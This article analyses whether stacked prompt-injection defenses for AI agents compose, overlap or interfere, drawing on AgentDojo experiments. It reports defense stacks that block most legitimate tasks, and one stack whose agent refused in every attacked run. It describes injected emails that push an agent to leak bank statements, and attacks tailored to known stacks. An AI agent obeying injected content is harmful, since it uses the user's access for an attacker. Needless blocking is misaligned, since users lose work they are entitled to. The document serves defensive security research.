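# Layered defenses against prompt injection: whether they compose, overlap or interfere

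## Prompt injection, the kinds of defense, and what it means for them to add up

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in outside content, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool call, so the attacker needs no access to the AI system. The name dates from 2022. Agents are systems in which a model calls tools that search, send, pay or delete on someone's behalf. Their spread has made the problem worse, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can control its actions as well as what it writes.

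Developers usually run several defenses at once. Each defense is a layer, and layers that run together in a fixed order form a stack. An extra layer may strengthen the stack, repeat work that another layer already does, or cause damage.

### Why a model can be hijacked

An assistant might handle email for an office manager who asks it to summarize the morning's messages and forward the plumber's invoice to the accountant. The assistant calls a tool that fetches the mail. One message comes from a stranger and contains a passage asking the assistant to send the company's bank statements to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the stranger has used the manager's access without logging in.

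The model may comply because the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the stranger's message all reach it as one run of text, and it processes all of that text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Nothing in that process separates commands from material to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older flaw that looks similar. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text apart so that the database engine never executes the text.

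A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can train it to favor instructions over data, or highlight which parts of the prompt are data, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the realistic aim is to make successful attacks rarer and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for building it.

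### Where each defense acts

An agent works in a loop. It takes in text, proposes a tool call, adds the result to its text, and repeats until it has an answer. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by where they act in this loop: on the text going into the model, on the use of tools, or on the content that tools return. For an email assistant, the first and third categories overlap a little, because the stranger's message is both a tool result and the model's next input.

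An input filter checks text for signs of injection and blocks what it flags. In the office example, it would drop the stranger's message before the model processed it. The weak form of filter searches for known bad phrases. David C warns against relying on this kind because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

Delimiters and spotlighting leave the message in place and label it. Delimiters mark the start and end of outside content, while spotlighting marks the untrusted text itself. Both hint to the model that the outside text is something to summarize, but the model can still follow instructions in it.

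Privilege separation limits what the model can touch while it handles untrusted text. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes somebody's content should have no more privileges than that somebody has. No office would let a random correspondent send out its bank statements, so the part of the assistant that reads strangers' mail should not have that power either. (CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, builds a whole agent around this kind of separation.)

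Tool restriction is a simpler defense that removes the tools the user's task does not need. If the manager had asked only for a summary, the assistant would have had no sending tool, and the theft would have failed however the model interpreted the message. But she also wants an invoice forwarded, so the assistant keeps the sending tool, and this layer does not prevent the attack.

An action check compares each proposed tool call with the user's request before the tool runs. If the user asked for an invoice to be forwarded to their accountant, the check allows that email but blocks one that sends bank statements to a stranger.

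Cleaning returned content means editing a tool's result before it goes back to the model. CommandSans, one of the cleaners that Chen and colleagues tested, removes text that resembles a command. It would remove the request from the stranger's message but leave the rest, so the summary could still mention that a stranger had written.

The output check is the last layer, and it inspects what the assistant is about to return. If the model had copied an account number or a link planted by the stranger into its summary, this layer could withhold it. It can't stop an email that a tool has already sent.

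### The case for stacking

The main argument for combining these layers is that they seem to miss different attacks, so one may catch what another misses. An attack that only distorts the summary involves no suspicious tool call, so tool restriction and action checks won't stop it, though a filter might. A message that resembles ordinary business mail may get past the filter, but the action check may then stop the attack.

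Safety engineers call this defense in depth. They often draw it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. The benefit of adding layers depends on how correlated their failures are. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper on AI safety techniques in general, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, meaning the techniques always fail together, that rate is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

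Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven architectural levels, including memory, tool execution and coordination with other agents, and argues that a control at one level cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on incoming mail would not catch an instruction that has been stored in the assistant's long-term memory since last month. This is a good reason to put defenses in several places, but it gives no reason to expect that two defenses on the same path, such as a filter and a cleaner that both process the stranger's message, will catch different attacks.

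Official advice also leans towards stacking defenses. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) again ranked prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition of its list of the ten main security risks for applications that use language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit both what the model may do and where its outputs may go. Recorded incidents alone would not have put prompt injection in the top ten. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean exploits reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the threat were smaller.

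When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition to the press, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, called for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". An article in SC Media's series with OWASP on the earlier 2025 list was more explicit about layering, and recommended "layered safeguards" together with strict boundaries.

The NCSC in effect recommends layered defenses. David C sets out four kinds of step: make developers aware of the problem, design the system so that it limits its own actions, make injection harder with techniques such as marking text, and log enough to notice an attack in progress. David C wants design to focus more on deterministic safeguards, which are rules that ordinary code enforces without a language model deciding anything, than on keeping hostile content away from the model. David C also warns buyers to be wary of any product whose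 maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

All this advice assumes but does not establish that the layers miss different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, study a related problem, jailbreaks, in which the attacker writes the prompt directly to get forbidden output from a model. They point out that the security literature recommends stacking safeguards as standard practice, but that nobody before them had measured whether any pair of safeguards misses different attacks. Researchers had mostly inferred this because the mechanisms look different. Older work on combined classifiers gives some reason to doubt it, since an attacker who finds a weakness that all the classifiers share can beat the whole set with the effort of beating one. Defenses against prompt injection could plausibly share such a weakness, because a filter, a cleaner and an action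 check that each use a language model all depend on how a model interprets text, some of which the attacker wrote.

### Attack success and utility

Researchers score an agent by running it on a set of tasks with and without attacks. Three rates matter most, defined here as in Chen and colleagues. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their exact goal. Benign utility is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task. Attacked utility is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.

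ASR and attacked utility can change independently. An assistant that forwards the invoice and also leaks the bank statements counts as both a successful attack and a completed task. One that gets stuck on the stranger's message counts as neither. ASR also counts only the attacker's exact goal, so sending the stranger the wrong document does not raise it, even though something has gone wrong.

A low ASR alone therefore proves little, because an assistant that refuses to open any mail also has an ASR of zero. One four-layer stack that Chen and colleagues tested had an ASR of zero against a fixed set of attacks but completed only 5% of its benign tasks.

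### The multiplicative benchmark

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of attacks succeed against the undefended assistant, 20% succeed when it has only an action check, and 10% succeed when it has only spotlighting. The check halves the success rate, and spotlighting cuts it to a quarter of its original level. If each layer cuts the rate by the same proportion with or without the other, using both should bring it down to 5% (40% × 1/2 × 1/4).

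In symbols, let p0 be the undefended rate, p1 and p2 the rates with each layer alone, and p12 the rate to expect with both:

p12 = p0 × (p1 / p0) × (p2 / p0) = p1 × p2 / p0

This is the multiplicative benchmark. It simplifies to p1 × p2 when every attack succeeds unless a layer stops it, because p0 is then 1. This holds, for example, when researchers score two detectors only on whether they flag each attack.

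An agent usually does not fit it, because the model ignores many injections even with no defense. In the main tests of Chen and colleagues, only 13.3% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.8% succeeded with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same tasks. Leaving p0 out of the office example would give an expected success rate of 20% × 10%, or 2%. A stack that let 5% of attacks through would then seem to fall short, even though each layer worked as well as it does alone.

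The benchmark and the best single layer together mark out three outcomes:

- The layers **compose** if the stack does as well as the benchmark or better. In the office example that means an ASR of 5% or less.
- They **overlap** if the stack falls between the benchmark and its best single layer, or only matches that layer. Here that is anything above 5%, up to and including 10%.
- They **interfere** if the stack does worse than its best single layer, in security or in utility. With an ASR above 10%, the manager would be safer with spotlighting alone.

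Two layers that each lose a few tasks will together complete fewer than the better layer alone, which counts as interference under the utility half of that last definition even if neither layer affects the other. The same proportional reasoning helps to judge the size of the loss. Suppose the assistant completes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks undefended, 72 with the action check and 76 with spotlighting. The pair should then complete about 68 (72 × 76 / 80). A result near 68 would reflect only the layers' separate losses, while a result of 50 would mean that the layers are making each other's losses worse.

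A stack can also compose on security but interfere on utility, as a pair with an ASR of 4% and 50 completed tasks does. Both results may have the same cause. Chen and colleagues note that a stack that blocks legitimate work can also suppress attacks, since an agent blocked from sending the invoice is also unable to send the bank statements.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

ASR does not show which attacks got through. For that, researchers need each layer's result on every case. A layer misses when it lets a harmful case through, and the joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer in the stack lets through. The miss correlation, written phi, is the correlation between two layers' misses on the same cases. Zero means no association, and 1 means that the two layers miss exactly the same cases. For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact identity:

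joint miss = p1p2 + phi × √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the two layers' individual miss rates. The first term is the share of attacks that would get past both layers if their misses were independent, and the second is the additional share that gets through because the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the product of their miss rates is 0.01 and the square-root term is 0.09. Their joint miss rate is therefore 0.01 + 0.09 × phi, where phi is the correlation between their misses.

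| phi | Joint miss rate | Of every 100 attacks that the first layer misses, the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.43 | about 4.9% | about 51 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

With a seemingly moderate correlation of 0.43, the pair lets through nearly five times as many attacks as independent layers would. The second layer still roughly halves what gets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that positive correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer, but some gain remains as long as that layer stops anything the first one misses. Phi can also be negative. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, but never the same ones, have a phi of about −0.11 and a joint miss rate of zero.

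However, phi can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 20%, at most 10% of attacks can get past both, so phi cannot exceed about 0.67, even when the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. One pair of layers can therefore have a lower phi than another pair without complementing each other better.

The result also depends on what counts as a miss. In the office example, 40% of attacks succeeded with no defense, 20% and 10% succeeded against the single layers, and 5% succeed against a pair that composes exactly. Counting every successful attack as a miss and putting those figures into the identity gives a phi of 0.25, which looks like overlap. Phi is positive here because the calculation credits both layers with stopping the 60% of attacks that the model ignores anyway.

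The identity also assumes that both layers work on the same original input in parallel, whereas a deployed stack runs them in sequence. If the first layer rewrites the stranger's email, the second receives the rewritten version, and its miss rate on the original may no longer apply. A handoff is the point at which one layer's output becomes the input of the next layer, the model or a tool. Even careful measurements of each layer's separate miss rate cannot predict what goes wrong at a handoff.

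## Thirteen defenses tested in 66 combinations

To tell whether a stack composes, overlaps or interferes, a researcher needs the attack success rate of the undefended agent, of each layer alone and of the whole stack, all on the same tasks and attacks. Chen and colleagues published these measurements for 13 defenses, alone and in 52 combinations, and their results include examples of all three outcomes.

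### AgentDojo and the thirteen defenses

The main tests ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates a Slack workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with email, a calendar and files. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarizing a day's appointments. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and puts the injection somewhere the agent will read it. Ordinary code then compares the simulated accounts, messages and files before and after the run to check whether the agent achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal, or both. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge too.

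Chen and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, both for the agent and for every defense that needs a model.

| Where it acts | Defense | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Text going into the model | InstructionPrevention | Adds reminders about the task |
| | PromptShield | Filters out suspected injections |
| | Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text |
| | Delimiters | Marks where outside content starts and ends |
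| | SecInfer | Checks content with extra model inference |
| | Paraphrasing | Rewrites untrusted text |
| | FocusAgent | Keeps only text relevant to the task |
| | SandwichPrevention | Repeats the user's instructions |
| | PIGuard | Blocks suspected injections |
| Available tools | ToolFilter | Removes tools the task does not need |
| Proposed actions | TaskShield | Checks tool calls against the request |
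| Returned content | CommandSans | Removes text that resembles a command |
| | PromptArmor | Neutralizes suspicious text |

ToolFilter comes from AgentDojo. Before reading any outside text, the model chooses the tools it needs based on the user's request, and the agent then runs with only those tools. This fails when the tools needed for the task are also enough to carry out the attack, as Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of their security cases.

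### The 66 variants

The 13 defenses can form 19,045 different stacks of one to four layers, counting different orders separately. Chen and colleagues chose five four-layer stacks that together include all 13 defenses. They tested each of the five and every smaller stack made by removing layers while keeping the rest in order. Without duplicates, that makes 66 variants: the undefended agent, 13 single layers, 27 pairs, 20 triples and five stacks of four.

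Each variant went through 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one, 40 for each of six families of attack wording. The attacks were fixed, so every variant received the same texts. Each completed task adds 2.5 percentage points to benign utility, and each successful attack adds 0.42 points to ASR.

Without defenses, the agent completed 80.0% of its benign tasks and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.3%. Combining Delimiters with ToolFilter lowered the ASR to 0.4%, and the agent still completed 77.5% of benign tasks. This pair also used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent, probably because the model didn't have to process descriptions of the tools ToolFilter removed. The stack of Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans lowered the ASR to 0.0%, but the agent completed only 5.0% of benign tasks and used about three times as many tokens as it did without defenses.

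The other four-layer stacks did not do much better. The table compares each stack with whichever of its defenses stopped the most attacks on its own.

| Four-layer stack | ASR | Benign utility | Best single layer | Its ASR | Its benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructionPrevention, PromptShield, ToolFilter, CommandSans | 4.2% | 40.0% | ToolFilter | 4.2% | 52.5% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | 0.0% | 5.0% | TaskShield | 0.8% | 57.5% |
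| Delimiters, SecInfer, ToolFilter, CommandSans | 5.0% | 57.5% | ToolFilter | 4.2% | 52.5% |
| Paraphrasing, FocusAgent, SandwichPrevention, TaskShield | 0.4% | 32.5% | TaskShield | 0.8% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard, ToolFilter, TaskShield, CommandSans | 0.0% | 10.0% | TaskShield | 0.8% | 57.5% |

TaskShield alone let through two of 240 attacks. Adding three more layers cut that to zero in two of the stacks and to one in another, while benign utility fell by 25 to 52.5 points. The two stacks built around ToolFilter were no more secure than ToolFilter alone.

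Averages over all variants with the same number of layers show a similar trade-off. ASR falls from 8.2% with one layer to 4.2% with two, 3.0% with three and 1.9% with four, while benign utility falls from 72% to 58%, 43% and 29%. (These averages, and the expected rates and counts of attacks and tasks that follow, are calculated from the published results.) Some of the fall in ASR comes from TaskShield, which is in three of the five largest stacks but is only one of the 13 single layers.

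*CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, includes a smaller AgentDojo test in which a single guard had the same problem. The guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but completed benign tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32.

### Three outcomes for security

The expected rates in this table come from the multiplicative benchmark. For three layers, it multiplies the undefended rate by all three proportions.

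| Stack | ASR of each layer alone | Expected ASR | Observed ASR | Outcome on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 11.2%, 4.2% | 3.5% | 0.4% | Composes |
| PromptShield, ToolFilter | 6.2%, 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% | Overlaps |
| Delimiters, SecInfer, CommandSans | 11.2%, 12.9%, 8.8% | 7.2% | 10.0% | Interferes |

Of the 240 attacks, 32 succeeded against the undefended agent, 27 got past Delimiters and 10 got past ToolFilter. If the two defenses worked independently, about eight attacks should have got past both, but only one did. A possible explanation is that ToolFilter is weak against attacks that use the same tools as the task, and Delimiters may help the model resist those attacks by marking outside content. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

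The result held up in a second test. Chen and colleagues ran the undefended agent and this pair on a separate sample of the same size and published the combined figures. Subtracting the original runs shows that 30 attacks in the new sample succeeded against the undefended agent and one succeeded against the pair.

PromptShield alone cut the number of successful attacks from 32 to 15, but it added no security when combined with ToolFilter. Ten attacks succeeded against the combination, when about five were expected, and ten also succeeded against ToolFilter alone. They were not necessarily the same ten attacks.

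The interference in the table appears when SecInfer is added to a pair that works well. Delimiters and CommandSans together let through five attacks (2.1%) and completed 82.5% of benign tasks. Adding SecInfer between them raised the number of successful attacks to 24 (10.0%) and cut benign task completion to 50.0%. CommandSans alone let through fewer attacks (8.8%). Every addition to Delimiters and ToolFilter also raised the attack success rate, from 0.4% to 2.9% with SecInfer, 3.3% with CommandSans and 5.0% with both.

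Under the three definitions, 15 of the 27 pairs compose on security, three overlap and nine interfere. Most of these labels are fragile, because 17 pairs came within two attacks of their better layer's own result and a rerun could easily move any of them into another category. The three largest gains came from pairing Delimiters with ToolFilter, CommandSans and SecInfer, and each of these pairs stopped between 9 and 16 attacks that its better layer had let through. Four pairs let through 7 to 10 more attacks than their better layer: InstructionPrevention with PromptShield, PromptShield with CommandSans, SecInfer with ToolFilter, and Paraphrasing with SandwichPrevention.

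### What the average pair gains

Chen and colleagues averaged the pairs in two groups. Thirteen pairs combine a defense that changes text with ToolFilter or TaskShield. Another thirteen consist of two defenses that change text, with the cleaners CommandSans and PromptArmor counted among them. (ToolFilter with TaskShield belongs to neither group.)

| Kind of pair | Average ASR | ASR gained over the better layer | Benign utility lost against the better layer |
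|---|---|---|---|
| Text with tools or actions | 1.7% | 0.5 points | 16.0 points |
| Text with text | 7.1% | 0.3 points | 19.8 points |

A developer who already runs the better layer of an average pair of defenses would therefore stop about one more attack in 240 by adding the other, but would lose six to eight tasks out of 40.

The first group's low ASR does not show that mixing different kinds of defense works better. TaskShield and ToolFilter are strong on their own, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups partly reflects which defenses are in them. TaskShield also leaves only two attacks for a partner to stop, which limits what the average can show.

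Results for text-with-text pairs varied widely around their average. Seven of the 13 pairs let through more attacks than their better layer did alone. Without the two pairs that include Delimiters, the average gain of 0.3 points becomes a loss of 0.8 points.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a different pair of layers, one that removes unnecessary private data from tool calls and one that cleans what the tools return. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the cleaner alone cut ASR from 57.7% to zero, and the agent completed 74.1% of benign tasks. With both layers, ASR stayed at zero, so the second layer added no measurable security, but benign utility fell to 58.4%. The layers' separate losses would predict 62.5%, so most of the drop is what adding a second layer would normally cause.

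### Lost tasks, expected and unexpected

By the strict definition, 25 of the 27 pairs that Chen and colleagues tested interfere on utility. Delimiters with ToolFilter is one of them, because the pair completed fewer benign tasks than the 92.5% that Delimiters completed alone. That definition is little help in choosing between pairs when nearly all of them interfere, so the proportional benchmark is more useful here.

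With Spotlighting alone, the agent completed 67.5% of benign tasks, and with CommandSans alone it completed 72.5%. If the two defenses acted independently, the agent would have completed about 61% with both (67.5 × 72.5 / 80), but it completed only 20.0%. With Spotlighting and TaskShield together, the expected rate was about 49%, but the agent completed 72.5%, more than with either defense alone.

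The benchmark predicts the pairs well on average, since their mean benign utility is less than two points below it, but it can be badly wrong for a single pair. PIGuard with CommandSans was 49 points below it (10.0% instead of 59%), while Spotlighting with TaskShield was 24 points above. A developer who knows how much each layer reduces benign utility can estimate the reduction for a typical pair, but still has to test a particular pair before relying on it.

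The 20.0% task completion rate for Spotlighting with CommandSans without an attack may exaggerate the damage. Under attack, the same pair completed 45.0% of user tasks. An attack should not help an agent complete its tasks, so the benign runs probably went unusually badly. Even 45.0% would be well below the 61% that the benchmark predicts for benign tasks.

Combining Delimiters with ToolFilter improved security in both samples, but it improved utility under attack only in the original runs. In those runs, the pair's utility under attack was 75.0%, against 63.8% for the undefended agent, and Chen and colleagues present this as a benefit of the pair. In the second sample, the same subtraction as before gives 54% for the pair and 59% for the undefended agent. The pair's benign utility also fell, from 31 of 40 tasks to 25.

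The four-layer stack with Spotlighting lost too much benign utility for sampling error to explain. Its layers' separate losses predict a benign utility of about 40%, but the stack reached only 5.0% in the original sample and 6.3% in the combined one. Chen and colleagues traced most of these failures to interactions between layers, such as one layer removing or altering text that another needed.

### Counting every call that changes something

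Because ASR counts only the attacker's exact goal, Chen and colleagues also measured the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeds or the agent calls any tool that can change something outside itself. These include tools that send messages, move money, edit files or make bookings, but not tools that only read, list or search.

The measure is flawed because it also counts changes that the user asked for. If the office manager's assistant ignores the stranger's message and forwards the invoice to the accountant, as requested, that run still counts. Without defenses, the agent made a state-changing call or fell for the attack in 53.9% of attacked runs. With Delimiters and ToolFilter, it did so in 47.9%, although almost none of the attacks still succeeded. Much of that 47.9% is presumably legitimate work.

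A very low state-changing rate can therefore mean that the agent has stopped working. The four-layer stack with Spotlighting had a rate of 0.0%, but it completed only 7.1% of user tasks under attack. After Chen and colleagues repaired part of the stack, it completed 34.6% of those tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Its state-changing rate also rose to 12.5%, which would make the repair look harmful if read alone.

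The state-changing rate is more informative when two variants complete a similar amount of work. Under attack, Spotlighting with TaskShield completed 60.0% of user tasks, close to the undefended agent's 63.8%, but its state-changing rate was 35.4%, compared with 53.9% for the undefended agent. Many of the missing calls were therefore probably ones that nobody had asked for.

Chen and colleagues suggest a finer version that would compare the recipient, file or amount in each call with what the user authorized. In the office example, it would count an email to the stranger but not one to the accountant.

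### Attacks tailored to a whole stack

All the results so far come from fixed attacks written without any particular stack in mind, but a real attacker may know what defenses a product uses. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote attacks for three complete stacks, using knowledge of each stack's layers and their order. They ran 100 attacks against each stack, then ran the same attacks on the undefended agent.

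| Stack | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, tailored attacks | ASR of the tailored attacks with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

An ASR at or near zero against fixed attacks therefore did not mean that a stack was close to unbreakable. The four-layer stack was no safer than Delimiters with ToolFilter in this test, despite its much higher cost. TaskShield with CommandSans has the highest ASR of the three, but it also faced the most effective attacks and stopped three quarters of those that worked on the undefended agent. Delimiters with ToolFilter cut successful attacks by a little over half, and the four-layer stack by less than half. Because each stack faced different attacks, the table does not reliably rank them.

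The four-layer stack's behavior is also hard to reconcile with the main results. The agent hardly ever finished its work there, and it never made a state-changing call in 240 fixed-attack runs. In the tailored test, however, 39% of its runs included such a call or ended in a successful attack, almost as many as the 41% without defenses. The agent was therefore active enough for an attacker to exploit it, possibly because the tailored test used tasks that this stack handles unusually well.

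In a separate test, Chen and colleagues aimed attacks at one layer at a time. Each of the 13 defenses ran in a pair, against ten attacks written for that defense. Three attacks succeeded in the 130 defended runs (2.3%) and ten in the undefended runs (7.7%). ASR fell for seven of the 13 pairs and stayed the same for six, but there were too few successes to compare the pairs with one another.

They also had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, search for attacks automatically, with up to five attempts per task and feedback after each one. It succeeded on one task against each stack, out of eight tasks for TaskShield with CommandSans and ten for each of the other two. The attack that beat the four-layer stack failed on the undefended agent. Chen and colleagues explain that the search had fitted the attack to the text after the stack's layers had changed it. If they are right, a layer's changes can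 create an opening for an attacker, although this is a single case.

Five attempts is a small number, and an attacker with more could exceed these figures. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed six rounds of attack revision against single defenses, and the results depended heavily on the model. PIGuard had stopped the fixed attack in every AgentDojo run with all five models tested. After the revisions, the ASR against it rose to 4.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini.

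### Other models and another benchmark

Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two other models as the agent. Benign utility changed considerably:

| Stack | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 80.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 77.5% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 50.0% | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | 5.0% | 47.5% | 50.0% |

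The ranking is the same for all three models, which supports the conclusion that the deepest stack reduces task completion the most. But the near-total collapse is specific to Gemini-2.5-Flash. With the other models, the four-layer stack still completes about half its tasks, and the lightweight pair loses 15 points instead of 2.5. Without single-layer results for those models, it is unclear whether their losses come from interference between layers or from each layer's separate effect.

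DeepSeek-V4-Pro also leaves almost nothing to measure on security, because its undefended ASR is only 0.8%. Fixed attacks show less about whether defenses compose when the model is more resistant, because nearly every variant scores close to zero.

Chen and colleagues cross-checked their results on a second benchmark, DTap. Its developers, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), describe it in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* and criticize AgentDojo for static tools and unrealistic injections. DTap has more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains. The cross-check used four of those domains (code, customer records, file systems and telecoms) and 20 attacked runs per variant, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent.

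Delimiters with ToolFilter had the highest benign utility in this test, at 85%, compared with 80% for the undefended agent. Its ASR was 5%, the same as with no defense and one more successful attack than with ToolFilter alone, so its security advantage did not show up in this small sample. Delimiters with SecInfer changed the most, falling from 77.5% of benign tasks completed on AgentDojo to 5% on DTap, where the agent refused in every attacked run. Spotlighting with TaskShield, which had done surprisingly well on AgentDojo, fell from 72.5% to 50%. Both the model and the tasks differ from the main experiment, so either could have caused these changes.

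### How much depends on the test setup

The outcomes also depend on the attack success rates with no defense and with a single defense, which vary widely between studies. Ma and colleagues tested the same model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, on three of AgentDojo's four settings with one fixed attack. Without defenses, 50.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly four times the 13.3% that Chen and colleagues measured. Spotlighting did not lower the rate in Ma and colleagues' test (54.5%), although it had cut the rate to 2.5% in Chen and colleagues' larger matrix.

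Part of the difference probably comes from averaging over six families of attack wording, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that wording has a large effect on attack success. The two teams' versions of Spotlighting may also differ. If the benchmark were calculated with the single-layer rates from *AutoDojo*, it would include no contribution from Spotlighting, and a stack containing Spotlighting would have to meet a much lower standard to count as composing.

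CommandSans, which is in four of the five large stacks, raises a similar problem. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to find and remove tokens that are instructions to an AI. They avoided prompting a general language model to do this, because an injection could hijack that model too. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the stronger of their two versions cut ASR from 34.7% to 3.5% with no loss of benign utility.

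The version in the 66 variants makes language-model calls and nearly triples token use. It cut ASR only from 13.3% to 8.8% and lowered benign utility by 7.5 points. Chen and colleagues therefore measured interference with their own implementation, and the original classifier might behave differently in the same stacks.

The published figures also contain small errors. One triple has a state-changing rate of 0.0% and an ASR of 0.4%, which is impossible because every successful attack counts towards both. The 58.7% for TaskShield with CommandSans on Qwen-Max cannot come from the 40 runs that Chen and colleagues describe. These errors don't affect the large differences, but they are another reason not to rely on differences of one or two attacks. With so few runs per variant, the uncertainty around any single interaction is large.

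Bhagwatkar and colleagues found two kinds of fault in AgentDojo. In some cases, the injection replaces information that the user's task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could complete the task. Some checks also mark a finished task as failed because the agent sent an extra message. Fixing both raised the attacked utility of an undefended GPT-4o agent from 60.9% to 72.2%. Such faults lower attacked utility for every variant but mostly don't affect benign utility, since there is no injection to overwrite anything.

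These defenses may do worse on more open-ended tasks than on AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (2026) compares five defenses on AgentDojo and on a new set of less predictable tasks, with GPT-4o as the base agent. Under attack, most of the defended agents completed more than half of their AgentDojo tasks. On the new tasks, the best agent completed 53.4%, and most of the others had very low attack success rates because they blocked so much legitimate work.

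## How one defense breaks another, and what repairs it

The stack of Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans completed two of its 40 benign tasks. The expected number, based on the losses each layer causes on its own, was about 16. To find out why, Chen and colleagues examined the records of the 38 failed runs. They then changed what some defenses pass to the next one and ran the stack again.

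### The 38 failed runs

The records include what each defense received and passed on, every tool call, and every parsing error. For each failed task, three authors compared the full stack's record with the records of its four defenses running alone and in smaller groups, then gave the failure one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding block | No defense fails this way alone, but the full stack does | 18 |
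| Upstream rewrite or removal | An earlier defense changed information that a later one used | 12 |
| Single component | One defense alone produces the same failure | 6 |
| Unclear | The records do not support a stable label | 2 |

By this count, 30 of the 38 failures (79%) came from interactions between defenses. The most common visible symptom was a malformed tool call. The agent often named its next tool in free text instead of JSON, the structured format the surrounding code expects, so no tool ran. In one such task, the agent made a valid tool selection with each defense alone but not with the full stack.

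The three authors, who had built the stacks they were judging, settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed beforehand. Other studies of agent failures include stricter checks. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a second annotator labeled 150 failures without seeing the earlier labels. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently judged which agent in a group had caused each failure and at which step. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

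If the labels in the audit are about as reliable, some of them are wrong. The total of 30 is more reliable than the split between 18 and 12, because the split depends on finding the exact point where a run went wrong. At least 11 of the 30 labels would have to change before interactions stopped being the majority.

At least seven of the 30 failures attributed to interactions were on tasks that TaskShield also failed when used alone, so getting the defenses to work together properly would not necessarily have saved all 30 tasks. TaskShield alone failed 17 of the same 40 tasks, and the full stack completed only two, so at least 15 tasks failed in both setups, perhaps in different ways. Only eight of the full stack's failures were labeled single-component or unclear, which leaves at least seven of those 15 attributed to interactions. The multiplicative benchmark puts the excess loss at about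 14 tasks, less than half of the audit's 30.

Results for the smaller stacks help to locate the problem:

| Defense removed from the stack | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| TaskShield | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| CommandSans | 57.5% | 0.4% |

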